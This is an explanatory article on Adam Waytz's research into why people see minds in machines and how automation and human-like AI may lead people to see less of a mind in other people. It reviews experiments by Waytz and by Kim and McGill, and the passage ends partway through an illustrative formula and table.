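# Adam Waytz on human-like machines, automation and the dehumanization of people

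## Who Adam Waytz is, and what humanizing and dehumanizing mean

Adam Waytz is a social psychologist at Northwestern University's Kellogg School of Management. Kellogg Insight, the school's research magazine, lists him as the Morris and Alice Kaplan Professor of Ethics & Decision in Management. He earned his doctorate at the University of Chicago and held a postdoctoral fellowship at Harvard. Waytz describes his subject as how people think about other minds. He studies it with the methods of social psychology and cognitive neuroscience, and also works on ethics, relations between groups and the psychological effects of technology. He has written for general readers in The New York Times, The Boston Globe, Harvard Business Review, Scientific American and Slate, among others, according to Edge, a website that publishes scientists' essays.

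Much of Waytz's research concerns two seemingly opposite mistakes: seeing minds in things that may have none, and failing to recognize the minds of other people. In his popular writing, he has argued that automation and digital life encourage the second mistake by hiding people from one another.

### Mind perception

Mind perception means judging whether, and how far, another being can think, plan and feel. Juliana Schroeder, a Berkeley psychologist who has often written with Waytz, distinguishes it in *The Ordinary and Extraordinary Struggle of Social Life* from mind reading, which means working out what is going on in a mind. For example, judging that a dog can feel lonely at all is mind perception, while judging that it is lonely this afternoon is mind reading.

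The mental capacities that people attribute to others fall into two groups. In *Dehumanization in Medicine*, Haque and Waytz (2012) follow earlier work by Gray, Gray and Wegner in calling them agency (the capacity to plan, intend and choose) and experience (the capacity to feel pleasure and pain).

| | Agency | Experience |
|---|---|---|
| A person | A colleague moves a meeting so that she can catch the early train | The same colleague burns her hand on a kettle |
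| A robot | A warehouse robot steers around a fallen box | A toy robot whimpers when a child drops it |
| A chatbot | A chatbot splits a travel request into steps and works through them | A chatbot replies that it is sorry to hear about a death in the family |

These are facts about the onlooker, who may credit the toy with pain and be wrong. The psychology of mind perception doesn't settle what the toy or the chatbot really has inside. People also attribute the two kinds of capacity unevenly. The subtitle of Waytz and Norton's *Botsourcing and Outsourcing* (2014) assigns robots to "thinking—not feeling—jobs". A chatbot that writes condolences doesn't fit neatly into that division.

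These judgments matter because people give moral standing to whatever they think has a mind. As Schroeder notes, they care for beings that seem able to suffer and feel free to use mindless things as tools. They also hold beings that seem able to reason responsible for their actions. Courts tried animals for crimes in periods when people more readily believed that domestic animals had minds.

### Why people see minds in machines

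To anthropomorphize, or humanize, something that is not human is to attribute human mental capacities to it. David Hume thought in 1757 that everyone humanizes everything. Waytz (2013), in *Making Meaning by Seeing Human*, credits Hume with identifying the right triggers but thinks he exaggerated, since people humanize in some circumstances and not in others. Epley, Waytz and Cacioppo (2007), in *On seeing human*, traced this variation to three psychological causes, and a person using a chatbot today can illustrate all of them.

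People humanize animals and objects partly because knowledge of humans comes to mind so easily. Everyone has a lifetime's experience of being a person and none of being a tiger or an alarm clock, and people reason from what they know. Small cues are enough to bring that knowledge to mind. *Are You Looking at Me*, Chicago Booth's plain-language account of the theory, mentions eyes and a voice. A chatbot answers questions in fluent first-person sentences, which until recently only people did. In *The Embodied Hijack*, Macrine (2026) proposes that the humanizing response depends on the signals a system gives off, whatever the user believes about the system. This hypothesis still needs testing, but it would explain why a user might thank a chatbot after insisting that it is only software.

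People also humanize because they want to predict and control what is around them, a motive psychologists call effectance. If a device behaves oddly, its owner can try to guess what it will do next by supposing that it wants something. The evidence for this cause is fairly good. In the first of five studies, Waytz and his colleagues asked people how often their computers malfunctioned and how much of a mind those computers had. The more malfunctions people reported, the more mind they saw. The causation could run the other way, since an owner who already thinks of a laptop as spiteful may remember more of its failures. But in three further studies, participants attributed more mental states to unpredictable gadgets and robots than to predictable ones. Brain regions that people use to think about minds were also more active. In the remaining study, the researchers paid some viewers to predict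 a robot's behavior, and those viewers humanized it more than unpaid viewers did.

A chatbot user faces the same kind of puzzle when the program has drafted nine good letters and then declines to write the tenth. "It's being difficult today," the user says, and rewords the request as if for a touchy colleague. Thinking this way probably makes the user feel that they understand the problem better. When Waytz and his colleagues had participants describe a puppy, a humanoid robot and other subjects, the participants felt better able to understand and predict a subject after describing it in human terms than after describing it objectively. Waytz left open whether they could actually predict it any better.

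The last cause is the need for company. In *Two Motivations for Two Dimensions of Mind*, Waytz and Young (2014) expect the wish for affiliation to increase the attribution of minds, because understanding other minds helps people cooperate and communicate. Someone who has just moved to a new city might start by asking a chatbot for recipes and, after a few weeks, be telling it about their day every evening. On the 2007 theory, loneliness itself should make this person see more of a mind in the chatbot, beyond any effect of the program's design. Laine Perfas (2026), in *When lonely hearts turn to AI*, describes the social use of chatbots as surging. The Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips* notes that chatbots tend to be agreeable, which spares users much of the vulnerability of talking to a person face to face.

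The theory fits today's machines better than those of 2007. A chatbot can trigger all three causes in one conversation, while a faulty printer back then might have triggered little besides the wish for control.

The same causes can work in reverse. Waytz, Epley and Cacioppo (2010), in *Current Directions in Psychological Science*, observed that knowing why people humanize things also helps to explain why they treat people as animals or objects. *Humanlikeness as design, anthropomorphism as inference* (2026), a paper on human–robot interaction, explains how this happens. People who see a homeless man as nothing like themselves do not use what they know about themselves to understand him. A boss who holds all the power has little need to predict what a subordinate will do, and Waytz cites experiments in which people in high-power roles were more likely to treat others as means to an end. By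 the same logic, a person with plenty of company has less reason to look for a mind in a stranger. If a chatbot can supply that company, other people might get less attention, but this is an extrapolation that none of these experiments tested.

### Denying a mind and overlooking one

Dehumanization is treating or regarding a person as having less of a human mind than that person has. It can involve either dimension, agency or experience. A nurse who discusses a patient's treatment in front of him as if he could have no view of it disregards his agency. A doctor who assumes that he will hardly feel the needle underestimates his capacity for experience. Vaes, Dapor and colleagues (2026), in *A Process Account of Dehumanization*, stress that dehumanization is a matter of degree. People can dehumanize a patient without disliking him or literally believing that he is an object.

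In *Overlooking Others*, Waytz and Schroeder (2014) distinguish two forms of dehumanization. The active form, dehumanization by commission, is overtly representing others as subhuman. The passive form, dehumanization by omission, is simply overlooking their mental capacities.

Researchers can study the active form of dehumanization by asking people about it directly. Kellogg Insight's *The Danger of Dehumanizing Others* describes seven studies in which Nour Kteily, Waytz and two colleagues asked participants to rate how evolved various groups were, using the "Ascent of Man" drawing, in which an ape turns by stages into an upright human. Low ratings strongly predicted support for retaliation against the group, including drone attacks.

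Omission doesn't require hostility. Schroeder traces it to "mere indifference" and expects it to be common because thinking about another mind takes effort. She describes an experiment in which participants moved objects around a set of boxes, following instructions from a director who could not see into all of them. When asked to move the smallest truck, participants had to ignore an even smaller one that only they could see. The wrong truck was the one 51% of children and 21% of adults reached for, and adults made the mistake more often when they had something else on their minds. Participants who made it bore the director no ill will, but forgot for a moment that the director had a different view.

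"Dehumanization" may seem too strong a word for so mild a lapse. Schroeder accepts that dehumanization is common on her definition, and this is easier to accept if dehumanization comes in degrees, as Vaes and colleagues argue. The findings about drone attacks concern people who openly rated others as less evolved, so they cannot be extended to a distracted customer. Showing that the passive form does harm requires separate evidence. *Dehumanization in organizational settings*, a review from the University of British Columbia, provides some evidence. It rejects the belief that everyday dehumanization at work is harmless and reports serious consequences for both victims and perpetrators.

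Passive dehumanization matters most where technology is concerned, as the example of a call-center worker shows. Suppose she is forty calls into her shift when a customer rings about a wrong bill. If he tells her she is too stupid to be anything but a parrot, he dehumanizes her actively, which he could have done in person long before call centers existed. More often he will have no opinion of her at all. He has spent six minutes pressing keys for a recorded menu, and he speaks to her in the clipped phrases that worked on the menu, as if she were the next item on it. It does not occur to him that she may be tired or may have no power to change the bill. He dehumanizes her passively because the telephone system took away the occasions on which he might have thought about her, even if nothing in the system lowered his opinion of her.

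Further automation can remove more of those occasions. In *Humans and Machines*, the slides for a talk, Waytz cited an Australian organization that receives nine million calls a year and uses voice recognition in place of security questions, which shortens the average call by 40 seconds. He presented this as a successful example of a partnership between people and machines that builds trust. Callers seem to lose little by not having to recite a date of birth, and they might even use the time for a friendlier conversation. But it matters which parts of the call disappear, and on a later slide Waytz listed the question of when technology hampers empathy and when it helps.

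If the company moves the worker to a text chat, the customer may not know that she is human. In seven experiments, Bluvstein, Zhao and colleagues (2024) found in *Imperfectly Human* that people were more inclined to think an online communicator was human if the communicator made a typing error and corrected it than if the typing was flawless. So a customer can mistake a worker who types carefully for a machine.

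### Two claims about technology

The call center illustrates what may be called the contact argument, that automation and screens dehumanize people by removing them from one another's view. Waytz makes this argument in a 2016 essay with Keywell and in his 2019 book *The Power of Human*. The machine need not resemble a person. It can be a ticket barrier that has replaced a ticket collector.

A different claim is that human-like machines lower our view of humans. On this account, the machines' resemblance to people causes the harm, so it could affect even someone who spends all day among other people. Researchers other than Waytz, chiefly Kim and McGill, ran the most direct tests. *Assimilation-induced dehumanization* (Dolan, 2025) reports Kim and McGill's experiments.

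The two claims are easy to confuse because one change can bring about both conditions. If a bank replaces its tellers with a talking, smiling avatar and its customers then grow colder toward other people, the cause could be either the loss of the tellers or the avatar's human likeness. To test the contact argument, a researcher has to vary how much people see of one another while keeping the machine the same. Testing the other claim means varying how human the machine seems, with human contact held constant, and then measuring what participants think of people. Evidence for one claim therefore doesn't support the other. The remedies also differ, since giving a ticket machine a face and a pleasant voice doesn't restore human contact and, if the second claim is right, makes the problem worse.

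### Popular writings on technology

Waytz has written about machines for general readers since at least 2014, and not always as a critic. The entries below draw on his list of *General Audience Articles* and on Kellogg Insight, which also publishes accounts of his research. He still writes about machines for scholars, most recently in a chapter with Gray, Yam and colleagues (2025), *The psychology of social robots and artificial intelligence*.

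- May 2014, *Slate*: why people are less likely to blame a driverless car for an accident if it has a name.
- June 2014, *The Wall Street Journal*, with Michael Norton: how to make robots seem less creepy.
- October 2014, *The Atlantic*: why robots could make excellent whistleblowers.
- 2016, with Keywell: an essay on automation and the loss of human contact.
- 2019, *The Power of Human*: his book, from which Kellogg Insight ran an excerpt in July on the appeal of handmade goods.
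- October 2019, Kellogg Insight: three ways for people and machines to work together.
- December 2019, Kellogg Insight podcast: how to divide work between people and machines.
- June 2023, Kellogg Insight, on his research with Shane Schweitzer and Kyle Dobson: why people suspect a bot behind political messages they disagree with.
- 2023, *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, with Moran Cerf: an essay on AI and human responsibility.
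- Undated, but after October 2024, Kellogg Insight, on his research with Monica Gamez-Djokic and Maryam Kouchaki: how people who feel threatened by automation play up their creativity.

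## How automation and screens hide people from one another

Waytz made the contact argument in a short essay with the entrepreneur Brad Keywell, *In an Automated World, Human Connections Can Still Thrive* (Keywell and Waytz, 2016). Their example is the Purple Line, the elevated train between downtown Chicago and Evanston. Commuters buy a fare card from a vending machine and touch it to a sensor. If the balance is too low, the card draws on their bank account. Digital signs show the waiting times, the doors open automatically, and only passengers who board or get off at the front can see the operator. Keywell and Waytz call this a "virtually 'human-free' experience".

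The essay is looser than the following list, but its argument comes to this:

1. Automation removes encounters between the people who provide something and the people who use it.
2. People who never encounter one another seldom think about one another's minds.
3. Workers take less care when they have nobody in mind to work for, and customers get less out of a service when they have no sense of anyone providing it.
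4. Automation therefore dehumanizes people, and organizations lose by it.

The commute illustrates the loss of encounters, but the claim about minds is harder to establish. Keywell and Waytz cite research by Nicholas Epley and Juliana Schroeder showing that train passengers avoid engaging with one another, and infer that they are even less likely to think about the programmers and track workers they can't see. But fellow passengers are in full view, and no machine stops them from talking. *Why We Avoid Connection (Even When We Crave It)* (Lehmiller, 2026) introduces an interview with Epley by describing an unspoken rule among strangers, "don't engage", which people follow even though brief conversations can make them happier. People may already have been avoiding some of the encounters that automation removed.

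There is also a problem of definition. Keywell and Waytz describe the harm of automation as "large-scale dehumanization, whereby people no longer engage with one another". By that wording, the loss of contact is itself dehumanization. If dehumanization instead means seeing less of a mind in someone, the argument still has to show that losing contact leads to it. The passive form of dehumanization comes close to making that connection, since dealing with a ticket clerk is an occasion to think about another mind. But a commuter at a vending machine has nobody in front of him to overlook, unlike one who ignores a clerk. Researchers would have to measure whether he goes on to think less about other people's minds.

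### The studies behind the essay

Keywell and Waytz cite a hospital study as evidence that workers do better when they think of the people they serve. In *It's Not All About Me*, Grant and Hofmann (2011) randomly placed one of three signs above each of 66 soap and gel dispensers. One sign read "Hand hygiene prevents you from catching diseases." Another replaced "you" with "patients", and a control sign read "Gel in, wash out." Hospital staff who did not know the hypothesis weighed the bags after two weeks without the signs and again after two weeks with them. Use rose from 37% of a bag to 54% under the patient sign and hardly changed under the other two.

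Nine months later the researchers posted the "you" and "patients" signs in separate units of the same hospital, where trained observers covertly watched the staff. In units with the patient sign, staff cleaned their hands 89% of the times they should have, up from 81%. In the other units the rate stayed at 80%.

Keywell and Waytz describe this as a study of doctors, but nurses accounted for 59% of the observations and physicians for only 17%. Physicians improved under the patient sign, from 21 of 29 occasions to 26 of 28, but these numbers are small. Each experiment measured the signs' effects for only two weeks, and Grant and Hofmann note that such effects often fade.

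It matters more for the contact argument that these workers met patients all day. The observers counted the moments before and after contact with a patient. The experiment changed one word on a sign and left that contact as it was, so it shows the value of a reminder. It also suggests that people can meet others face to face without keeping their interests in mind. Grant and Hofmann's explanation was that health workers overestimate their own immunity to disease but not their patients', which has little to do with how much of a mind they see in a patient.

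The essay's other main study fits the argument better because it varied what people could see of one another. In *Creating Reciprocal Value Through Operational Transparency*, Buell, Kim and Tsay (2014) studied the grill of a university dining hall, where an opaque wall separated the cooks from the customers. They put one iPad in the kitchen and another where customers ordered, and linked them with silent video that could run in either direction or both. Over two weeks, they surveyed 328 customers and timed 589 grill items.

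| Who could see whom | Satisfaction with the food (1 to 7) | Preparation time, as a share of standard time |
|---|---|---|
| Neither side | 4.68 | Baseline |
| Customers saw cooks | 4.87 | 95.0% (no reliable difference) |
| Cooks saw customers | 5.15 | 115.7% |
| Both | 5.49 | 86.8% |

When only the cooks could see the other side, customers liked the food about 10% more, though nothing had changed from their side. This was most likely because the cooks made better food, and they also took longer over it. When cooks and customers could see each other, satisfaction was 17.3% above the baseline and the cooks worked faster than before. The published abstract of *Creating Reciprocal Value Through Operational Transparency* gives larger gains, 22.2% in quality and 19.2% in speed. One cook told the researchers that when customers can see the work, "they appreciate it, and I appreciate that".

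This is good evidence that seeing customers can improve work. It is weaker evidence about automation, because a wall had hidden the cooks and a pair of screens revealed them. A follow-up experiment also raises doubt about what customers gain from contact. Buell and colleagues showed participants videos of a sandwich counter from the customer's side. Those who watched the chef make the sandwich valued the service more than those who saw neither the chef nor the work. In another version, the video showed participants handing the order to the chef, who then made the sandwich out of view. They valued the service no more than those who never saw him. Visible effort made the difference, so a clerk who slides a ticket under a glass screen might add little to a commute.

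Keywell and Waytz also mention a study in which customers who watched sandwiches being made enjoyed the experience more. In the 2014 version, all 48 customers received ready-made sandwiches, but some first waited in view of the sandwich makers. Those customers rated the station as more valuable but were no more satisfied with the sandwich.

The essay's evidence about products is the "handmade effect", from research led by Stijn van Osselaer. Across four studies, shoppers found products more attractive when a label said they were handmade, largely because such products seemed to contain love. Shoppers were more inclined to buy handmade gifts for people they loved, but not for more distant recipients, and they paid less of a premium when they wanted the best-performing product. Queensland University of Technology (QUT, 2025) describes a more recent experiment in which shoppers imagined buying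 a mug as a gift. A handmade label raised the price they would pay only among people low in "locomotion", a psychologist's term for the urge to keep moving and get things done. Shoppers may well value the love they see in a handmade product without thinking about what its maker knows or wants.

None of these experiments replaced a person with a machine. Their main outcomes concerned soap, food, speed and price, and none measured whether anyone came to see another person as having less of a mind. They support the essay's claim that reminding people of one another can be good for business, but concluding from them that automation dehumanizes people requires a fairly large inference.

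### Making people visible again

Keywell and Waytz recommend reminding workers whom their work helps. One way is for customers to thank them in person, in writing or on video. The idea comes from Grant, who suggests it for both waiters and bankers. Keywell and Waytz also praise the accounting firm KPMG, which asked employees to design posters about the social impact of their jobs. One example described auditing as "championing democracy", because KPMG had audited the voting in South Africa's first democratic election. They write that employee engagement "skyrocketed", but give no figures and no comparison group.

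Keywell and Waytz recommend showing customers that somebody is at work on their behalf. Posters on the Purple Line, for example, could point out the human care behind the journey. They acknowledge that researchers had studied the customer side less, but later work gives their recommendation some support. Fuchs, Kaiser and colleagues (2021) found in *The value of making producers personal* that personal information about a product's maker can increase preference for the product and willingness to pay.

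Another concern is that some workers never meet each other, such as a railway's data analysts and its mechanics. The essay suggests having them talk by video conference and rewarding employees who go out of their way to connect. For example, the sandwich chain Pret a Manger gives staff bonuses that they must spend on others.

Most of these remedies make people aware of one another again without bringing them back into contact. If a poster is enough to do this, the problem with automation is that it removes reminders of people, which is easier to fix than the loss of the people themselves. The hand-washing signs also suggest this.

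### The wider argument of *The Power of Human*

Three years later, in *The Power of Human*, Waytz extended the argument from the workplace to everyday life. The publisher describes an existence that is "increasingly human-free", with technology standing between people even when they do interact. According to the jacket summary, the unprecedented access to other people that technology gives us "has ironically freed us from engaging with them". Unlike a ticket machine, which removes a person from view, a social network supplies so much information about a person that a conversation seems unnecessary. Someone can follow a friend's moods every day without ever calling them.

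In the book, Waytz also claims more for human presence than he did in the essay, arguing that it makes experiences feel significant, inspires moral behavior and moves people to act. One example is the appeal of handmade goods, and Kellogg Insight introduced its excerpt on the subject as an explanation of why people still equate human effort with value. Family Action Network's *The Power of Human*, an announcement for a talk on the book, warns that dehumanizing others "opens the door to shocking aggression and brutality". The book covers power differences in violent conflicts as well as social connection at work.

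The argument's breadth makes it more ambitious and harder to test. The book's jacket cites research in which people with stronger relationships had twice the survival rate of people with weak ones. This finding is a reason to value relationships, but it doesn't show that people with fewer of them think less of other people's minds.

### What online contact does to empathy

A year before the book appeared, Waytz and the psychologist Kurt Gray examined evidence on how the internet, mobile apps and virtual reality affect people's capacity and tendency to recognize others' thoughts and feelings and respond well to them, in *Online Technology and Sociability* (2018). These outcomes are much more closely related to dehumanization than satisfaction with a sandwich is.

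Waytz and Gray first compared average empathy in 63 countries, using a survey of 104,365 people, with the share of each population that was online. People in more connected countries reported less empathy, with a correlation of −0.31 on a scale from −1 to 1. But more connected countries tend to be more individualistic, and when Waytz and Gray analyzed both factors together, neither reliably predicted empathy. American survey data from 2002 showed a correlation of −0.07 between empathy and time spent on email, which would account for about half of one percent of the variation in empathy between people. Time spent on the web in 2004 had no reliable relationship with empathy. They called the results largely inconclusive.

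They concluded from the wider literature that online technology should help when it adds to relationships that are already deep, with the frequent, rich exchanges that let close friends know each other's thoughts. In a study that followed 942 Dutch adolescents, greater use of social media predicted later gains in understanding and sharing others' feelings, though not in concern for others. Online technology should do harm when it draws people away from deep relationships toward superficial ones. In one experiment, students who spent five days at a camp without screens improved at recognizing emotions more than a comparison group did. The camp also gave them five days of one another's company, so the improvement may not have come from the lack of screens.

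Finally, online contact should help people who would otherwise have little social contact. Several small studies found that virtual environments improved the social skills of autistic participants, although one of them included only three children. Virtual reality may also bring people closer to groups they normally keep at a distance. In one experiment, researchers led young people to feel economically threatened by the elderly. The young people reported more empathy for the elderly after inhabiting an elderly person's body in a simulation.

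This account is sensible, but almost any result would fit it unless researchers establish beforehand how deep the relationships that technology displaced were. Waytz and Gray describe the literature as sparse and mostly correlational, and they call for experiments that randomly assign people to use technology.

Their conditions also fit the Purple Line poorly. A fare machine replaces a few words with a clerk, a very superficial encounter, so their reason for expecting harm hardly applies. A defender of the essay could reply that shallow encounters matter too, because they are the only ones most people have with strangers. For example, *Phones Undermine Social Connectedness in Men*, a later study that takes up the review's ideas, observes that a phone supplies directions faster than a stranger can, so the user benefits but doesn't ask a stranger.

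### When company makes distant people seem less human

Waytz's own experiments complicate the idea that contact humanizes people. He and Epley published four of them in 2012 as "Social Connection Enables Dehumanization". Kellogg School of Management's *The connection disconnection* (2011) describes the experiments. In three, participants who thought about someone close to them were more likely than a control group to deny humanlike mental states or traits to people outside their circle, or to find it acceptable to treat others like animals.

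In the remaining experiment, participants completed the study in a laboratory with either a friend or a stranger in the room. They looked at photographs of 11 men described as detainees responsible for plotting the attacks of September 11, 2001. Participants with a friend dehumanized the detainees more and were more willing to endorse harming them by methods that included waterboarding and electric shock. A friend's presence might have made people less guarded about endorsing torture, but that would not explain the other three experiments, where participants only had to think of someone close.

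Waytz and Epley's explanation was that the company of others had already satisfied the wish to connect. Pacific Standard's *Strong Social Bonds Promote Health, Belonging — and Torture* quotes their conclusion that connecting with others "moves them further from people from whom they are disconnected". In The Daily Northwestern's *Q&A with Kellogg prof Adam Waytz* (2011), Waytz said he recognized a milder version in himself when too many social obligations left him feeling overextended.

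The contact argument therefore has to account for whom people are in contact with. If automation removes encounters with strangers, people have fewer occasions to think about strangers' minds. If it also makes them lonelier, they should have more motive to do so, since Waytz and his colleagues found that loneliness increases humanizing. The experiments don't show which effect is larger, so the argument's prediction is uncertain. They do suggest that a commuter who spends the journey messaging close friends on a phone may be less inclined to notice the other people in the carriage than one who is merely bored, though Waytz and Epley did not test this.

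The experiments also lend some support to the contact argument. Waytz and Epley expected anything that disconnects people from others, such as anonymity, to enable dehumanization. Automated services create a good deal of anonymity.

### Worry about automation and hostility to immigrants

Waytz later studied automation directly. Gamez-Djokic and Waytz (2020), in *Concerns About Automation and Negative Sentiment Toward Immigration*, reported 12 studies with 31,581 participants. Seven used surveys from the United States and Europe between 1986 and 2017. People who thought automation more harmful to workers tended to have more negative attitudes toward immigrants. The link held after the researchers adjusted for political ideology and for worries about other threats to jobs, such as companies moving work overseas (Association for Psychological Science, *Automation Fuels Anti-Immigration Fears.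 Time to Rethink How We Talk About It?*).

Four more studies linked concern about automation to support for restrictive immigration policies. They traced the link to perceived competition for jobs and other resources, and to perceived threats to the group's values and identity. In the final experiment, participants advised a company that needed to cut costs through layoffs. Some read that the company would restructure its departments, and others read that it would automate many tasks. The automation group chose to lay off a larger percentage of immigrants. This experiment provides the clearest causal evidence in the set, though the company was imaginary.

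Other researchers' results are mixed. *Misattributed blame* (2021) used a nationally representative American survey from 2016 and found that workers in jobs at higher risk of automation were more likely to favor restrictions on immigration. It proposes that people blame immigrants because they discount the role of machines, whereas Gamez-Djokic and Waytz found hostility among people who were worried about machines. Axios' *Automation, immigration and fear* (2019) describes three studies in which the MIT political scientist Baobao Zhang told people about likely job losses from automation and found no shift in their views on immigration. General information about the labor market may have less effect than a decision about whom to dismiss.

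*Could a rising robot workforce make humans less prejudiced* raises the possibility that people tend to fear either robots or immigrants, but seldom both. Its examples are Donald Trump, who warned about immigration, and Barack Obama, who warned about automation. Two politicians' speeches are weak evidence compared with three decades of surveys, but they show that a person can worry about one without worrying about the other.

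In his talk on humans and machines, Waytz presented the immigration research as an answer to how automation affects attitudes toward humans. The research suggests that the prospect of automation can make people treat one another worse, but whether they also see less of a mind in immigrants is a separate question. A participant can agree that immigrants' values clash with those of most Americans while crediting immigrants with every human capacity, and a rival for a job may seem fully able to plan and choose. This hostility also does not depend on anyone being out of sight. A machinist who fears that a robot will take one of two jobs could come to resent the immigrant who works beside him every day.

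## Whether human-like machines lower our view of humans

In 2026 the columnist David Brooks took the claim that human-like machines lower our view of humans to a wide audience in *The Atlantic*. The claim rests on four premises:

1. Human-like design leads people to attribute minds to machines.
2. Attributing minds to machines changes how people judge humans.
3. The change is downward, so that humans seem to have less of a mind.
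4. People who see less of a mind in humans treat them worse.

Waytz's research on why people humanize objects supports the argument's first premise. His work with Kteily is consistent with the last premise, but it showed only that people who openly rate a group as less evolved tend to support harming it. The argument is weakest in the middle, and other researchers ran the experiments that test that part directly.

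### Mistaking people for bots

Waytz's closest evidence on this question concerns political posts on Twitter. In *Political bot bias in the perception of online discourse*, Schweitzer, Dobson and Waytz (2023) ran four studies, each with about 500 Americans, to test whether partisans are quicker to suspect that a post came from a bot (a program that posts automatically) when they dislike the views in it.

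Participants in the opening study rated replies to tweets from 1 (definitely a human) to 7 (definitely a bot). Republicans rated the liberal replies 3.69 on average, compared with 3.17 among Democrats. Democrats rated the conservative replies 4.39 on average, compared with 3.82 among Republicans. The bias was uneven, since Republicans did not rate liberal replies as reliably more bot-like than conservative ones. Democrats may have had some grounds for suspicion, because political bots had mostly promoted conservative causes, so the researchers compared how the two parties judged the same tweets.

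They then repeated the test with eight tweets by ordinary users and eight from the Internet Research Agency, the Russian operation that tried to disrupt American politics in 2016. Participants could tell the two apart to some extent, rating the human tweets 3.29 and the Russian ones 4.26. But the party bias was about the same for both. The agency was a "troll factory", so people may have written some of the supposed bot tweets.

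In the final study, participants read a tweet praising a politician from the other party, either Ted Cruz or Joe Biden. The researchers told half of them that a human had posted it and half that a bot had. On a seven-point scale, participants rated the mental capacities of the supposed human at 3.57 and those of the supposed bot at 2.12. They also trusted the bot's message less and were less willing to take it seriously.

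Denying that a bot has a mind does it no wrong, but suppose a reader mistakes a retired teacher's tweet for a bot's. He denies that she can think and feel without forming any opinion of her as a person, and he sees no need to answer because he believes nobody is there. This is an odd kind of dehumanization, because he considered whether there was a mind behind the tweet and so did not simply overlook her, but he also did not knowingly judge a human being to be subhuman.

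Some studies measured suspicion of bots and another measured its consequences, but no participant went through the whole sequence, which Schweitzer and colleagues present as a possibility. The link with wider hostility was weak. In a study of tweets disputing the 2016 and 2020 elections, people with a stronger bias attributed less of a mind to the other party, but the correlation was only −0.12, which accounts for between 1% and 2% of the variation. A popular summary by Schweitzer, Dobson and Waytz for Kellogg Insight includes the claim that the bias is "making society even more polarized", which goes well beyond what that correlation shows.

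The reader who takes a teacher for a bot also makes a different mistake from the one in the four premises, since he has not humanized a machine. The paper comes closest to the claim when it suggests, as a topic for future research, that deceptive technology might lead people to distrust machines and then other people.

### The dancing robot and the empathic program

In *AI-induced dehumanization*, published online in 2024 and in print in 2025, Hye-young Kim of the London School of Economics and Ann McGill of Chicago Booth tested the claim in five main experiments. They predicted that a machine's apparent emotional ability, more than its intelligence, would make it seem human enough to affect how people see one another.

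They first showed 195 people a short video of Atlas, a two-legged robot. Half saw it dance to music, and half saw it do parkour. Everyone read the same description of Atlas as a search-and-rescue robot. Participants then rated their support for three ways of treating workers: replacing factory meals with shakes, housing staff in tiny capsule rooms, and tracking warehouse workers' every movement with a wristband. Average support was 3.04 on a seven-point scale after the dance video and 2.64 after the parkour video, though the difference for wristbands was not reliable on its own.

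Both averages are below the midpoint, so the dance is better described as softening people's opposition to harsh treatment than as making them favor it. Viewers of the dance saw more of a mind in the robot, but still thought it had little capacity for feeling. They rated its capacity for experience at 1.76 out of 7 on average, compared with 1.45 after the parkour. If such a small difference affects how people treat workers, a chatbot that talks about its feelings might have a larger effect. But the dance may have affected people in some other way. Kim and McGill checked whether it had made them crave power, think the robot more advanced or dislike humans in general, and found no reliable differences. However, they did not measure how much of a mind participants saw in people, which is the middle step of the argument.

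A later experiment by Kim and McGill filled that gap and looked at feeling and thinking separately. They had 651 people read about one of three fictitious AI services: a therapy program that responded to subtle emotions, a program that diagnosed illnesses from scans and medical conversations, or one that only summarized survey answers. Participants then rated humans in general on eight items, such as whether a person would be "mechanical and cold, like a robot". Higher scores meant more dehumanization.

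Participants who had read about the therapy program scored 3.12, compared with 2.92 for the diagnostic program and 2.86 for the survey program. The difference between the last two was not reliable, although participants thought the diagnostic program was somewhat better at planning and thinking. So people's view of humans may drop when a machine seems to have feelings, but not when it only seems clever. The drop was clearest on the items about warmth and emotional depth.

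### Gift cards and donations

The two remaining experiments that found a drop also measured choices with real consequences. In one, 280 people read one of two versions of an article about AI. One version ended by describing systems that understand emotions and respond with empathy. The other ended by explaining that AI makes mistakes about emotions and cannot really feel them. Participants then placed AI and an average person on a scale from 0 (an object with no intelligence) to 100 (a mentally and emotionally mature human).

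The article about empathic AI raised the rating of AI from 26.6 to 40.9, and its readers rated the average person lower, at 77.8 instead of 83.4. The gap between the two ratings was therefore about 20 points smaller, with about 14 of those points coming from the higher rating of AI and fewer than 6 from the lower rating of people.

Participants next read about harsh conditions in Amazon's warehouses and chose whether they would want an Amazon or a Costco gift card if they won a $25 draw. Of those who had read about empathic AI, 65% chose Amazon, compared with 52% of the others. Kim and McGill interpret this as a sign that the first group cared less about the workers, but an enthusiastic article about AI might also have made people warmer toward a technology company. In the statistical model, the path from seeing AI as more human, to seeing people as less human, to choosing the Amazon card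 had an estimated effect of 0.04, while the article's total effect was 0.51, so most of the difference in choices probably had some other cause.

The last experiment avoids the problem with Amazon. Kim and McGill told 331 people about a virtual assistant for customer service. One group read that it adapted its tone to customers' emotional needs, and the other that it wrote a summary so customers wouldn't have to repeat themselves to a human operator. The first group rated the operator's humanness at 83.7 and the second at 88.3. Participants could then give a 25-cent bonus to a fund for the mental health of customer service staff. About 37% of the first group donated, compared with 50% of the second. Here too, the humanness ratings accounted for little of the difference in donations, 0.03 of a total effect of 0.54. The second description mentioned an operator, which may also have reminded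 people of the staff, though both groups had to think about an operator to rate her.

These experiments are good evidence that a description or a short video can shift people's judgments a little. Kim and McGill registered their plans in advance, used several kinds of machine and found similar results in supplementary studies. In one of those, giving an AI agent a human-like appearance reduced donations to a humanitarian charity, but giving one to an ordinary product did not.

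The experiments leave some doubt about whether the more human-like machines lowered people's view of humans or the less human-like ones raised it. All five main experiments compared one machine with another, and none included people who had read or seen nothing about machines. In the gift-card experiment, half of the participants had just read that AI lacks real emotion, which may have raised their opinion of humans. The therapy experiment is stronger evidence that human-like machines lower it, since a program that summarizes surveys should not do much to improve people's view of humans. The participants in these main experiments also never talked with a machine, and Kim and McGill describe the effects as at least temporary.

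### How assimilation works

Kim and McGill explain how a higher opinion of machines can lower the opinion of people through assimilation, a shift in which the judgment of one thing moves toward that of another. In older research, people who had just thought about a politician involved in a scandal trusted politicians in general less, because they had included that politician in their idea of the group. Kim and McGill propose that people can likewise include a machine that seems to have a mind in their idea of a human. Since people still think the machine has less of a mind than a human does, including it lowers the average.

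A simple formula makes the logic clearer, though it is only an illustration and not one that Kim and McGill use. Let P be the humanness people normally see in a person, M the humanness they see in a machine, and w the weight, from 0 to 1, that the machine has in their idea of a human. Then:

judgment of a person = P − w × (P − M)

All the ratings in this table are invented, and P is always 90.

| The machine seems | Its humanness (M) | Its weight (w) | Judgment of a person |
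|---|---|---|---|
| A mere tool | 20 | 0 | 90 |
| To have some feelings | 40 | 0.1 | 85 |
| Almost human | 80 | 0.3 | 87 |
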